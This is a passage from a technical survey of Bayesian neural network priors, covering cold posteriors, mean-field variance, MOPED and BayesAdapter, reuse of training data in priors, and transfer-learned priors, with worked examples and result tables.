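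This contradicts Wenzel and colleagues' result for the same text network, and augmentation can't explain the disagreement. It might instead come from the sampler or the prior. Wenzel and colleagues used a sampler that needs less compute and a prior variance of 1, while Izmailov and colleagues used HMC and chose a variance of about 1/40 by validation. Because both the prior and the inference differ, the comparison doesn't show which one caused the original problem.

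In the HMC study, widening the prior hardly hurt performance. Izmailov and colleagues suggest that this is because a wide prior favours networks that make very confident predictions. Beyond some width, the probabilities are already close to 0 or 1, so widening the prior further barely changes them. The networks' average prediction can still be well calibrated because the confident networks disagree with each other.

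They also compared three families on the film reviews. The logistic distribution has somewhat heavier tails than a Gaussian, and the mixture combines two Gaussians of different widths.

| Prior | Accuracy | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 86.6% | 0.029 | 0.311 |
| Mixture of two Gaussians | 86.3% | 0.025 | 0.317 |
| Logistic | 86.9% | 0.024 | 0.304 |

Each row comes from 80 samples of a single chain, so differences this small could be noise.

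HMC can also serve as a reference for checking methods that need less compute. The next table gives each method's accuracy on clean and corrupted CIFAR-10 images, followed by the share of clean images on which its top prediction matched HMC's. For HMC itself, that share compares one chain with the other two. SGLD (stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics) is the basic form of stochastic-gradient MCMC. The cyclical sampler refines it by adding momentum and repeatedly raising and lowering the step size.

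| Method | Clean | Corrupted | Match with HMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6% | 70.9% | 94.0% |
| Ordinary training | 83.4% | 71.0% | 85.5% |
| Ensemble of 50 | 88.5% | 77.0% | 91.5% |
| Mean-field variational inference | 86.5% | 75.4% | 88.8% |
| SGLD | 89.3% | 78.8% | 91.5% |
| Cyclical sampler | 89.6% | 76.4% | 92.7% |

Test accuracy alone can't show which method approximates the posterior best. SGLD did best on corrupted images, while HMC, which approximates the posterior more closely, did about as badly as a single ordinary network. The prior is probably the cause, because it leaves the weights random in directions where the training images never vary.

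Cooling the posterior made HMC's predictions much more robust to noise in the images, which fits this account. A weight that the data don't constrain has variance $\gamma^2$ at $T = 1$ but only $T\gamma^2$ in a cold posterior. Tempering only the likelihood would leave that variance at $\gamma^2$, so it would not help with these weights. The cold posterior here corrects for a fault in the prior, even though the inference is nearly exact.

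### Layer-wise scaling in small networks

In *Layer wise Scaled Gaussian Priors for Markov Chain Monte Carlo*, Jawla and Kelleher (2025) studied much smaller networks, with two hidden layers of 12 units, on eight tabular datasets. They used the No-U-Turn Sampler, a version of HMC that sets the length of each simulated path automatically. They compared a Gaussian prior whose variance depends on each layer's width with Gaussian, Laplace and Cauchy priors that have a scale of 1 in every layer.

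The width-scaled prior made sampling up to four times faster, with similar or better classification performance. Under the unscaled Gaussian, the signals grew from layer to layer and sampling was difficult. The Laplace and Cauchy priors also caused numerical errors. A prior can therefore look bad because it makes inference harder, leaving the sampler further from the posterior after the same number of steps.

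Jawla and Kelleher then tempered the likelihood, using temperatures of 0.1 and 0.01. With the unscaled Gaussian prior, cooling helped on none of the eight datasets. With the scaled prior, it helped on two, Iris (flower measurements) and Yeast (proteins classified by their location in the cell), although they write in their conclusion that the effect did not appear in any of the eight.

They suspect that uneven class sizes are the cause, because they had balanced the classes in the other six datasets but not in these two. To correct for this, they multiply each example's log-likelihood by $N/(CN_k)$, where $N$ is the number of training examples, $C$ the number of classes and $N_k$ the size of the example's class. In a two-class dataset with 90 and 10 examples, each example in the larger class gets a weight of 0.56 and each example in the smaller class gets a weight of 5. On Iris and Yeast,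 this weighting improved classification more than cooling did.

That evidence is suggestive at best. The full Iris dataset has 50 flowers of each species, so the training data could have been unbalanced only if the split was uneven. A prior that was too narrow would also explain the result, since the scaled prior is narrower than the unscaled one and tempering the likelihood weakens the prior's influence. Jawla and Kelleher could have distinguished the two explanations by cooling the whole posterior or by widening the scaled prior.

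### Four prior families and seven inference methods

On a large network, HMC and long runs of stochastic-gradient MCMC take more compute than most people have. Cheng and colleagues therefore asked how the prior and temperature affect the methods used in practice. They compared Gaussian, Laplace, Cauchy and Student-t priors under seven methods on MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10. The temperature applied to the whole posterior and ranged from 1 down to $10^{-7}$. They trained without augmentation and repeated every setting with three random seeds.

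Two of the methods, Blundell and colleagues' Bayes by Backprop and the newer optimiser IVON, use mean-field approximations. The third is a Laplace approximation that ignores correlations between weights and treats the network's output as a linear function of small changes in the weights. The other four are particle methods, which train a set of networks together, like a deep ensemble, but add a force that pushes the networks apart. Stein variational gradient descent (SVGD) and Wasserstein gradient descent (WGD) compute this force from the distances between the networks' weights, and the function-space version of each uses the differences between their outputs instead.

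| Methods | Response to cooling | Overall performance |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes by Backprop, IVON | Strong improvement | Weakest, even at their best temperatures |
| Laplace approximation | Varied | Good NLL but poor ECE |
| SVGD, WGD | Little change | Strong, often matching or beating ordinary training |
| Function-space SVGD and WGD | Slight improvement | Strong |

For any one method and dataset, the curves for the four priors nearly coincided. The differences between methods were much larger. Fortuin and colleagues had also found that the prior made little difference in their mean-field experiments, although it clearly mattered when they used MCMC. They thought the mean-field approximation was too crude to reflect the prior's influence.

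Flat curves like those of SVGD and WGD are not evidence that the prior is right or the inference accurate. Cooling doesn't move the most probable weights, so networks that each sit near a peak of the posterior will predict almost the same thing at any temperature. A method that produces such networks may barely represent the posterior's width, but it can still be the best choice in practice.

The study was also poorly suited to revealing differences between priors. It used one fixed scale for each family, so it didn't test the effect of tuning the scale. Cheng and colleagues chose the learning rate and batch size by validation accuracy, which may have favoured settings with poor uncertainty estimates. They attribute spikes in the Laplace approximation's NLL and calibration curves to this choice. They also computed all four of their measures (accuracy, NLL, ECE and the root of the Brier score)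 on test images from familiar classes, whereas Silvestro and Andermann had found large differences between priors mainly on classes that the network had never seen.

### Why mean-field inference can be too uncertain

Sharpening a mean-field posterior can help, which is surprising because mean-field inference has a reputation for overconfidence. Odgers, Riegler and colleagues (2026) explain this in *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* using linear regression, where they can calculate the exact posterior.

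In the earlier two-weight model with all 24 training points at $(1,1)$ and a prior variance of 1, the exact posterior has errors in the two weights that nearly cancel in their sum, which has a variance of $2/193$, or about 0.010. The mean-field fit treats the weights as independent, so the errors no longer cancel, and the variance of the sum is $2/97$, or about 0.021. Mean-field inference therefore gives about twice the correct variance on inputs like the training data, but far too little variance for the difference between the weights.

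More weights make the problem worse. Suppose all 24 training inputs are the same vector of length 1, with $P$ equal entries. The exact variance of the prediction is $1/97$ at the training input and 1 in any direction perpendicular to it. The mean-field variance is $1/(1 + 96/P)$ in every direction. Cooling the whole posterior multiplies this variance by the temperature $T$ and leaves the mean unchanged, so one can calculate the $T$ that would correct the variance in a given direction.

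| Weights | Exact variance, familiar input | Mean-field variance | Correct $T$, familiar input | Correct $T$, unfamiliar direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0.51 | 49 |
| 32 | 0.010 | 0.25 | 0.041 | 4 |
| 1,024 | 0.010 | 0.91 | 0.011 | 1.1 |

With 1,024 weights, the mean-field network is almost as uncertain after training as before. A cold posterior corrects this, even though the prior and likelihood are both right and the data are not augmented.

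Odgers and colleagues proved that in linear regression with a Gaussian prior of equal variance on every weight, the mean-field predictive variance, averaged over the training inputs, is never smaller than the exact one. They also fitted several real regression datasets with 500 fixed nonlinear features. The temperature that brought mean-field predictions closest to the exact ones was always below 1 for familiar test data, but was higher for out-of-distribution data, often above 1.

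There is less evidence for neural networks. Odgers and colleagues trained two networks on a one-dimensional curve with IVON, and the one with 512 units per layer was much less certain around the data than the one with 16. They had no exact posterior for comparison, so part of the difference could come from the true posteriors rather than the approximation. In Izmailov and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, by contrast, mean-field predictions on ordinary test images were more confident than HMC's. Their mean-field fit started from a trained network with small variances, which may have kept the approximate posterior narrow. The theory fits Cheng and colleagues' finding that mean-field methods gain most from cooling, but nobody has shown that it is the main reason for that gain in large networks.

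### An order for diagnosis

Cheng and colleagues recommend choosing the inference method first, then the temperature, and only then the prior family. Together with the earlier tests, that suggests the following procedure:

1. Start with a Gaussian prior whose variance is scaled by layer width, and run a prior predictive check.
2. With that prior and $T = 1$, compare several inference methods and a deep ensemble. If a small version of the problem is feasible, compare their predictions with HMC's.
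3. For the best one or two methods, try temperatures from 1 downwards in steps of about a factor of three. Choose by NLL on validation data, and repeat without augmentation.
4. Run the same temperatures on synthetic data from the prior, with several draws of the weights.
5. Vary the prior scale, then the family and structure, and repeat the temperature sweep for each serious candidate.

| Result | Most likely cause |
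|---|---|
| Cold posteriors win even on synthetic data | Inference |
| They win on real data only with augmentation | The likelihood's treatment of augmented copies |
| They win on real data without augmentation, but a different prior improves $T = 1$ and removes the gap | Prior |
| They win on real data under every prior tried | Curated labels, another fault in the likelihood, or a prior not yet tried |

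A method that passes on synthetic data can still fail on real data, whose posterior may have a more difficult shape. The last three rows therefore apply only if the method also came close to HMC on the small version.

Checking the inference before the prior doesn't work if the starting prior is very bad. In Pomponi and colleagues' experiments, mean-field networks with a prior scale of 0.01 failed to converge, and comparing methods under that prior would mostly show which ones it doesn't affect. The order is also wrong when inference is exact or nearly so, as in linear regression or a small network with well-converged HMC chains. The prior and likelihood are then the only remaining possible causes of poor results, so the modeller should examine them first. With very little data, a validation set may be too small to choose a temperature reliably, while the prior has more influence than usual.

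Unfamiliar inputs are the most serious exception. With 1,024 weights in the linear example, a temperature of 0.011 makes the mean-field variance correct on familiar inputs. In directions the training data did not cover, the same temperature reduces the variance from 0.91 to 0.010, although the correct value is 1. Validation on data that resemble the training data would favour this temperature and not reveal the error. If the application depends on recognising unfamiliar inputs, the modeller needs to include some in the validation data and test the prior before choosing a temperature.

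## Using a trained network's weights as the prior

A prior can be centred on a trained network's weights, since they already fit the data. In the best-known published results, most of the benefit probably came from starting the Bayesian training at good weights, which doesn't require changing the prior. Taking the prior from the same data used for the Bayesian training can also make the model overconfident.

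### Four uses of trained weights

Papers on two-stage schemes often don't distinguish between four uses of the trained weights $w^*$. The table applies each use to the earlier one-weight model, with four observations averaging 2 and a prior scale of 1. Training without weight decay gives $w^* = 2$.

| Use of $w^*$ | What happens | Posterior mean, standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Optimisation or sampling begins at $w^*$, and the prior stays centred on zero | 1.60, 0.45 |
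| Prior mean | The prior is $\mathcal{N}(w^*, \gamma^2)$ | 2.00, 0.45 |
| Source of the prior covariance | The prior also copies its width from the first stage, here 0.5 | 2.00, 0.35 |
| Fixed features | The weight stays at $w^*$, and only later layers are Bayesian | 2.00, 0 |

Using trained weights only as a starting point for inference does not change the exact posterior. It can still change an approximation to the posterior, because optimisation may settle near the starting point and a sampler may stop before it has moved away. Similarly, the Laplace approximation centres its Gaussian on the trained weights, but the prior can stay centred on zero.

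The prior covariance also determines which combinations of weights can change easily. A modeller can estimate this covariance from the curvature of the loss or from the weights reached late in training.

### MOPED step by step

MOPED (MOdel Priors with Empirical Bayes using DNN) uses the trained weights both as the prior mean and as the starting point. Krishnan, Subedar and Tickoo (2020), in *Specifying Weight Priors in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks with Empirical Bayes*, describe the method for mean-field variational inference:

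1. Train an ordinary network by maximum likelihood to get the weights $w^*$.
2. Give each weight a Gaussian prior with mean $w^*_j$ and variance 1.
3. Start the approximate posterior at the same mean, with standard deviation $\delta |w^*_j|$, where $\delta$ is a small number such as 0.1.
4. Train the means and standard deviations with the usual variational objective, keeping the KL term at full strength.
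5. Predict by averaging over draws from the fitted posterior. Krishnan and colleagues used 40.

The code stores each standard deviation as $s_j = \log(1 + e^{\rho_j})$, which keeps it positive. Step 3 therefore sets $\rho_j = \log(e^{\delta|w^*_j|} - 1)$. Another version draws $\rho_j$ at random around a chosen value, but Krishnan and colleagues warn that very large networks can be sensitive to this choice because their weights differ so much in size.

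The table gives their accuracies. The middle column is mean-field inference from a random start.

| Data | Ordinary network | Mean-field, random start | MOPED |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCF-101 (human actions in videos) | 85.1% | 2.9% | 86.7% |
| UrbanSound8K (city sounds) | 81.7% | 14.3% | 81.9% |
| Diabetic retinopathy (photographs of the retina) | 84.2% | 84.3% | 85.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 56-layer ResNet | 92.6% | 89.6% | 92.7% |
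| CIFAR-10, 20-layer ResNet | 91.1% | 87.8% | 91.6% |
| FashionMNIST | 92.1% | 90.6% | 92.3% |

UCF-101 has 101 classes, so an accuracy of 2.9% is barely better than guessing. Getting mean-field inference to work at all on such a large video network was notable at the time. Krishnan and colleagues point out that earlier work on weight priors had mostly used small models and simple datasets.

They also ran a benchmark in which a model diagnoses the retina photographs it is most certain about and refers the rest to a doctor. With half the photographs referred, MOPED reached 93.7% accuracy on the other half, compared with 92.4% for an ensemble of dropout networks, 88.1% for mean-field inference without MOPED and 86.1% for an ordinary network. This is good evidence that MOPED ranked its predictions usefully by uncertainty. Like AUROC, the benchmark depends only on that ranking, so it doesn't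 test calibration. The paper reports no ECE or NLL.

### What did the work

Compared with the random start, MOPED changes the starting means, the starting widths and the prior mean all at once. Krishnan and colleagues did not test these separately, but the KL term shows how much the prior mean could matter. With a prior mean of $\mu$, the earlier formula for one weight becomes

$$\log\frac{\gamma}{s} + \frac{s^2 + (m - \mu)^2}{2\gamma^2} - \frac{1}{2}.$$

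A trained weight of 0.05 with $\delta = 0.1$ gives $m = 0.05$ and $s = 0.005$. With $\gamma = 1$, the KL divergence is 4.79833 nats (units of natural logarithm) if the prior is centred on the trained weight and 4.79958 nats if it is centred on zero. The difference is 0.00125 nats, or about 0.03%. Nearly all of the divergence comes from the posterior being 200 times as narrow as the prior, which doesn't depend on the prior mean.

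The prior mean would matter if the prior were much narrower. *Bayesian Deep Learning for Convective Initiation Nowcasting Uncertainty Estimation* (2025), a weather-forecasting study that uses MOPED, sets the prior scale to $0.1|w^*_j|$ instead of 1. For a weight of 0.05, moving that prior's mean to zero would add 50 nats.

The size of the KL term can also explain why the random start failed on UCF-101. Krishnan and colleagues count about 171 million parameters in the Bayesian video network, a mean and a width for each of roughly 85 million weights. At 4.8 nats per weight, the KL term starts at about 410 million nats. UCF-101's standard training split has about 9,500 videos, and going from random guessing to perfect predictions on all of them improves the log-likelihood by only 44,000 nats. A network can then achieve a better objective by ignoring the labels, as with the narrow priors in Pomponi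 and colleagues' experiments.

MOPED instead starts with a network that has already learned the labels. The network can stay accurate if training ends before the widths grow much, but then it isn't close to the optimum of its training objective. This is an inference from the formula, since Krishnan and colleagues don't report the final widths.

Other work also suggests that the starting point matters a great deal. *Good Initializations of Variational Bayes for Deep Models* (2018) reports that independent Gaussians can reach state-of-the-art performance on CIFAR-10 with VGG16, a large image classifier, if they start from sensible values. That experiment introduced the KL term gradually. In another experiment, with over a million weights, the KL term completely dominated the objective, and fitting the prior variances during training fixed this.

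### BayesAdapter: a trained start with a zero-mean prior

*BayesAdapter* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) provides the most direct test of MOPED's prior mean by leaving it out. It starts variational inference at the trained weights but keeps a Gaussian prior centred on zero. It calculates the prior's variance from the weight decay used in pretraining, so pretraining and variational inference use the same prior, which doesn't depend on the trained weights. The variance is 0.1 for CIFAR-10, with weight decay $\lambda = 0.0002$ and 50,000 images, and 0.0078 for ImageNet.

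They fit two kinds of posterior. One is the usual mean-field Gaussian. The other is an ensemble of 20 networks that share most of their weights. In each layer, network $c$ multiplies the shared weight matrix $\bar{W}$, entry by entry, by the outer product of its own two vectors:

$$W^{(c)} = \left(l^{(c)} r^{(c)}\right) \circ \bar{W}.$$

The shared matrix starts at the trained weights. For ResNet-50, the 20 networks together need only 6% more parameters than one.

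Bayesian fine-tuning lasted 12 epochs (passes through the training data) on CIFAR-10 and 4 on ImageNet. The table gives accuracy, NLL and ECE. The MOPED row comes from a comparison by Deng and colleagues, who ran MOPED on CIFAR-10 with the same kind of mean-field posterior.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 96.92%, 0.131, 0.0198 | 76.13%, 0.962, 0.0373 |
| Mean-field from scratch | 96.95%, 0.099, 0.0074 | 75.97%, 0.944, 0.0183 |
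| Mean-field, trained start | 97.10%, 0.101, 0.0091 | 76.45%, 0.930, 0.0289 |
| Mean-field, MOPED | 96.92%, 0.100, 0.0100 | not tested |
| Shared-weight ensemble from scratch | 96.88%, 0.133, 0.0188 | 75.12%, 0.987, 0.0202 |
| Shared-weight ensemble, trained start | 97.13%, 0.094, 0.0058 | 76.80%, 0.916, 0.0129 |
| Deep ensemble of 5 | 97.40%, 0.087, 0.0057 | not tested |

Moving the prior mean from zero to the trained weights made little difference. Accuracy fell by 0.18 percentage points, or 18 test images, and NLL and ECE barely changed. MOPED also fitted the training data more closely, with a training loss of 0.0143 instead of 0.0191. Deng and colleagues conclude that a prior centred on the trained weights regularises too little. That is plausible, but they report the MOPED result without error bars and don't state the prior variance they used for it.

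Starting from trained weights improved the shared-weight ensemble on every measure. With the mean-field posterior, it improved accuracy but gave worse ECE than training from scratch on both datasets, clearly so on ImageNet. The from-scratch result on CIFAR-10 shows that mean-field inference can reach 97% accuracy on a large network without a trained start. The failures in Krishnan and colleagues' experiments may therefore be partly due to their prior scale or training settings.

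To check whether the gains came merely from extra training, Deng and colleagues fine-tuned ordinary networks on ImageNet without the Bayesian part. Accuracy barely improved and overconfidence got worse. They also report that fine-tuning the shared-weight ensemble took 24 minutes, compared with 400 minutes for training it from scratch. The 24 minutes exclude training the starting network, so fine-tuning saves the most time when someone else has already published one.

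### Why the starting widths matter

Deng and colleagues also report the final values of the objective on CIFAR-10, which show how far training was from its optimum. The KL term, divided by the number of training images, was 2,384 when training started from scratch and 2,807 when it started from trained weights. Fitting the labels can improve the objective by at most $\log 10 \approx 2.3$ per image over random guessing. Both networks therefore had a much worse objective than one that ignored the images. The fine-tuned network was more accurate than the one trained from scratch, but its objective was worse.

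The network has about 36.5 million weights, so the KL term is 3.3 nats per weight when training from scratch and 3.8 when starting from trained weights. If the means contribute little to this term, the typical posterior width was about 1/43 of the prior scale from scratch and 1/77 after fine-tuning. The fine-tuned network, which had the narrower posterior, also had the higher ECE.

The widths grow slowly because of how the KL term acts on them. Its gradient with respect to $\log s_j$, after dividing the objective by $N$, is

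$$\frac{1}{N} - \lambda s_j^2,$$

which can't exceed $1/N$, or 0.00002 for CIFAR-10. Suppose training uses plain gradient descent with batches of 128 images and a learning rate of 0.1. In 12 epochs, or about 4,700 steps, the KL term can then widen the posterior by at most 1%. A typical momentum setting raises that to about 10%. The likelihood usually pushes the other way, because noisy weights predict the training labels less well.

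With such settings, the model's final uncertainty depends heavily on the starting widths, the learning rate and the number of epochs, none of which is part of the prior or the likelihood. In MOPED, $\delta$ could matter more than the prior scale. An optimiser that rescales each gradient, such as Adam, can change the widths much faster, so switching optimisers may also change the uncertainty.

*Efficient and Scalable Bayesian Neural Nets with Rank-1 Factors* (2020) discusses the same trade-off. It recommends starting with posterior widths close to zero because the gain in accuracy justifies a minor loss in calibration. It also suggests that starting this way may be one reason Bayesian networks underperform, since a posterior that starts narrow may never widen enough.

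### Adversarial and generated images

BayesAdapter's epistemic uncertainty failed to pick out two kinds of out-of-distribution image from ordinary test images. These were adversarial images, which an attacker alters slightly to make the network give a wrong answer, and fake photographs from an image generator. Deng and colleagues measured this with average precision, which is 1 for perfect separation and equals the share of out-of-distribution images for random guessing.

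The mean-field version scored 0.307 on adversarial CIFAR-10 images. If there were equal numbers of adversarial and ordinary images, guessing would score 0.5 and the lowest possible score would be $1 - \log 2 \approx 0.307$. In that case, the network was less uncertain about practically every adversarial image than about the ordinary ones. The attack targeted the averaged prediction, so it was likely to produce confident mistakes. On ImageNet, with 1,000 fake photographs mixed with 50,000 real ones, guessing would score 0.02, and the network scored 0.013. Ordinary training and most of the other Bayesian methods did about as badly.

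Their remedy adds a term to the objective that rewards epistemic uncertainty on a set of unusual images, up to a threshold. The scores rose to 0.985 for adversarial CIFAR-10 images and 0.848 for fake ImageNet photographs, while accuracy fell by 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points. But the training set included 1,000 fake images from the same generator as the test images, so the second score is little evidence of how well the method detects fakes from other generators. With the added term, the result also no longer approximates the posterior for the stated prior.

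### Using the same data twice

Bayes' rule assumes that the prior doesn't depend on the data used to update it. A prior centred on weights trained on the same data violates this assumption. A simple example shows how much harm this does.

Suppose $n$ observations have an unknown mean $\theta$ and Gaussian noise with known variance $\sigma^2$, and their average is $\bar{y}$. With the prior $\mathcal{N}(\mu, \gamma^2)$, the posterior has

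$$\text{variance} = \left(\frac{1}{\gamma^2} + \frac{n}{\sigma^2}\right)^{-1}, \qquad \text{mean} = \text{variance} \times \left(\frac{\mu}{\gamma^2} + \frac{n\bar{y}}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

Setting $\mu = \bar{y}$ makes the posterior mean equal to $\bar{y}$, so the prior no longer shrinks the estimate. The posterior variance does not depend on $\mu$, so the posterior is as narrow as with a zero-mean prior. The calculation still counts the prior as independent evidence, even though its mean comes from the same data.

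Copying the first-stage variance as well makes this worse. With a flat prior, the first stage gives $\theta$ a posterior variance of $\sigma^2/n$. If the second stage uses $\mathcal{N}(\bar{y}, \sigma^2/n)$ as its prior and updates on the same observations, the posterior variance is $\sigma^2/2n$, half of what it should be. A nominal 95% interval then extends $1.96/\sqrt{2} = 1.39$ true standard errors on either side of $\bar{y}$ and covers $\theta$ only 83% of the time. A third pass through the same data would reduce coverage to 74%.

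The prior scale determines how serious the problem is. The next table uses $\sigma = 1$ and $n = 4$, so the standard error of $\bar{y}$ is 0.5.

| Scale of a prior centred on $\bar{y}$ | Posterior standard deviation | Coverage of a nominal 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.499 | 95% |
| 1 | 0.447 | 92% |
| 0.5 (copied from the first stage) | 0.354 | 83% |
| 0.1 | 0.098 | 30% |

In a network, these figures apply to weights that the data constrain. For other weights, the prior mean depends on how the first stage was trained. For example, a weight attached to a pixel that is always black receives no gradient from the likelihood. Plain maximum likelihood training leaves it at its random initial value, which becomes its prior mean, while weight decay shrinks it towards zero. If the prior scale is also proportional to the trained weight, a weight that has shrunk this way has almost no prior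 uncertainty. Like the EmpCov prior, such a prior is overconfident if the weight matters for new inputs.

### Empirical Bayes and splitting the data

Krishnan and colleagues justify MOPED as a form of empirical Bayes, an approach from the 1950s that estimates the prior from the data. The usual justification for empirical Bayes is that a few prior parameters describe many unknowns. For example, a researcher who estimates test scores for 1,000 schools can use all of them to estimate a common mean and variance, so each school has very little influence on its own prior. MOPED instead estimates a separate prior mean for every weight, so it doesn't pool information across weights in this way.

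If a modeller fits both the mean and the width of each weight's prior by maximising the marginal likelihood, the prior collapses to a single point and the uncertainty disappears. The same happens when estimating a mean from $n$ observations with noise variance $\sigma^2$. The marginal likelihood of the sample mean $\bar{y}$ under a prior centred on $\bar{y}$ with standard deviation $\gamma$ is proportional to $1/\sqrt{\gamma^2 + \sigma^2/n}$, which is largest when $\gamma = 0$. MOPED avoids this collapse by fixing the prior variance at 1.

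A learned prior can still be useful. In *Last Layer Empirical Bayes*, Villecroze, Wang and Loaiza-Ganem (2025) build on the finding that a deep ensemble can be interpreted as a posterior under a learned prior that depends on the data. They train a flexible prior for the output layer only and describe the method as a compromise between a standard Bayesian network and an ensemble. The method performed on par with existing approaches. Ensembles often predict well, so a prior that depends on the data isn't necessarily bad, but using one removes the usual guarantee that the posterior's width is right.

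The better defence of MOPED is that its prior is wide. In the one-weight model, a prior with variance 1 adds as much information about the weight as one observation, so with 100 observations, using the data twice reduces the posterior variance by only about 1%. But where the data determine a weight well enough to make this prior harmless, the prior has so little influence that centring it on zero would have given nearly the same result.

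Splitting the data removes the problem. In the example, the prior could be $\mathcal{N}(\bar{y}_A, 1/2)$, where $\bar{y}_A$ is the average of two of the four observations, and the other two could be used to update it. The posterior is then centred on the average of all four, with the correct standard deviation of 0.5, and its 95% intervals contain the true value 95% of the time.

The second stage's prior must take both its mean and its width from the first stage's posterior. With a prior scale of 10 around $\bar{y}_A$, the final standard deviation would be 0.71, almost the same as without the first two observations. For a neural network, carrying over the width requires estimating a covariance from the first stage, and this estimate is only approximate. Splitting the data also leaves less for each stage. Training the first network on a different dataset avoids the split, but that dataset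 must be similar enough to the one used in the second stage.

### A prior mean that made predictions worse

Even a prior that uses none of the training labels can do harm if its centre and scale don't fit together. Alvi and Arróyave (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming for Materials Science*, asked language models to write the weights of a small network directly as text, given a description of the inputs and the target, such as the composition and hardness of an alloy, but no labelled examples. The networks had 16 hidden ReLU units, and the results below are for weights written by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2.

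The written networks were useful predictors. Alvi and Arróyave used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for no relation, to measure how well the networks' predictions ranked unseen materials. On five sets of experimental alloy data, the networks from Opus 5.5 scored between 0.64 and 0.79 without any labels.

They then added a written network to several Bayesian methods and tested them on six tasks, with 10 or 20 labelled examples. When the written network's output served as a baseline and the Bayesian network learned only the remaining error, the average score of Monte Carlo dropout rose from 0.54 to 0.65. Starting from the written weights raised a deep ensemble's score from 0.50 to 0.58 but lowered HMC's from 0.45 to 0.40. A converged chain doesn't depend on where it started, so the HMC chains probably hadn't run long enough. Centring a Gaussian prior with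 variance 1 on the written weights lowered HMC's score from 0.45 to 0.21.

Alvi and Arróyave attribute this to the shape of the written networks. A typical network for the alloy tasks used only 5 or 6 of its 16 hidden units, with large weights, and the prior held the other units at zero. That is probably only part of the explanation, because an ordinary zero-mean prior also centres every unit on zero.

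The large weights offer another explanation. Adding independent noise to both weights has very different effects on the three equivalent ReLU units from the earlier example:

| Incoming and outgoing weight | Their product | Standard deviation of the product, noise of 1 | Standard deviation of the product, noise of 10% of each weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | 6 | 3.7 | 0.85 |
| 6 and 1 | 6 | 6.2 | 0.85 |
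| 0.1 and 60 | 6 | 60 | 0.85 |

Two networks that make identical predictions can lead to very different priors. Before running HMC, Alvi and Arróyave rescaled each written unit's incoming weights to a length of 1. These tasks have 15 to 24 inputs, so adding noise with variance 1 to every incoming weight typically gives each unit a noise vector of length 4 to 5. This noise overwhelms the written weights, and the large outgoing weights then amplify it, so draws from such a prior would look very little like the network at its centre.

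When the prior scale is proportional to the weight, rescaling a unit no longer changes the prior on its function, as the last column shows. The drawback is that weights near zero can hardly move, so the 10 or so unused units in a written network would remain unused.

The written baseline avoided these problems because it affected predictions directly and left the Bayesian network's weights free, but it had its own calibration problem. Alvi and Arróyave fitted a slope and an offset to adjust the baseline to the labels, then reused those labels to fit the Bayesian model. With five labels and a Gaussian process as the Bayesian model, nominal 95% intervals covered 63% of unseen alloys. Averaging over plausible slopes and offsets raised coverage to 79%, slightly above the 76% of a Gaussian process without the baseline.

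Trained networks usually spread their computation over many more units than these written ones, so a prior centred on trained weights may not do as badly. A modeller can detect the problem before any inference with a prior predictive check that compares each draw's predictions with those of the original network.

### Building and testing a pretrained-weight prior

1. Train the first network with weight decay, so that unused weights don't keep their random initial values. If there is enough data, reserve some for the Bayesian stage.
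2. Start the Bayesian stage at the trained weights with a zero-mean prior whose variance matches the weight decay. This is the baseline to beat.
3. Run the same training with the prior centred on the trained weights. Keep the starting widths, learning rate and number of epochs the same in both runs.
4. Try several prior scales, from about a tenth of the typical weight up to 1, and run a prior predictive check at each.
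5. Vary the starting widths by a factor of ten and double the training time. If the uncertainty changes, it depends on the optimisation settings as well as on the prior and the data.
6. Compare NLL, calibration and out-of-distribution detection on data that neither stage has used.

If centring the prior makes no difference in step 3, the zero-mean version is the better choice because it doesn't use the data twice. A centred prior is more useful when the first network learned from other data and the current dataset is small, because that network's weights then contain information that the current data lack.

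## Learning the prior from other data

A prior learned from a different dataset doesn't count the current data twice, but it only helps if good weights for the new task lie near good weights for the old one. In the best-known experiments, such a prior gave large gains over ordinary fine-tuning of a pretrained image classifier. A replication got much better results from ordinary fine-tuning, which left gains from the prior of between zero and more than 8 percentage points, depending on the dataset.

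### One weight, two tasks

Let $D_S$ be the data from the old (source) task and $D_T$ the data from the new (target) task. Applying Bayes' rule to one after the other gives

$$p(w \mid D_S, D_T) \propto p(D_T \mid w)\, p(w \mid D_S), \qquad p(w \mid D_S) \propto p(D_S \mid w)\, p(w).$$

The source posterior becomes the prior for the target task. Each dataset is used only once, so the problem with MOPED does not arise. But the formula has the same $w$ in both likelihoods, which assumes that one set of weights is right for both tasks. If the best weights differ, the source posterior is too confident about the target task, and a larger source dataset makes this worse.

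The one-weight model illustrates the downside. Suppose that 100 source observations average 2. Under a flat initial prior, the source posterior has mean 2 and standard deviation 0.1. The target task has only four observations. The modeller multiplies the variance of the source posterior by a factor $\lambda$ before using it as the prior for the target task. Each cell in the table gives the typical (root mean squared) error of the posterior mean, then the coverage of a nominal 95% interval.

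| $\lambda$ | Prior scale | True target weight 2 | True target weight 2.3 | True target weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.02, 100% | 0.29, 0% | 0.96, 0% |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.14, 100% | 0.26, 98% | 0.73, 9% |
| 100 | 1 | 0.40, 97% | 0.40, 97% | 0.45, 95% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.50, 95% | 0.50, 95% | 0.50, 95% |

Ignoring the source task would give an error of 0.50. With the unwidened prior and a true weight of 3, the error is almost twice that, and the interval almost never contains the true value. *Formal Bayesian Transfer Learning via the Total Risk Prior* (2025) calls this negative transfer and describes calibrating intervals that draw on source data as a major open problem. Widening the prior limits the harm but also discards information. At $\lambda = 100$, even a perfectly matched source only reduces the error from 0.50 to 0.40.

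If the weights of related tasks typically differ by $\delta$, the right prior variance is $0.01 + \delta^2$. For $\delta = 0.3$, that means $\lambda = 10$. A single source task gives no information about $\delta$, so the modeller has to tune $\lambda$ on target data or learn $\delta$ from many tasks.

### Building the prior from a pretrained network

Shwartz-Ziv, Goldblum and colleagues (2022), in *Pre-Train Your Loss*, built such a prior for image classifiers:

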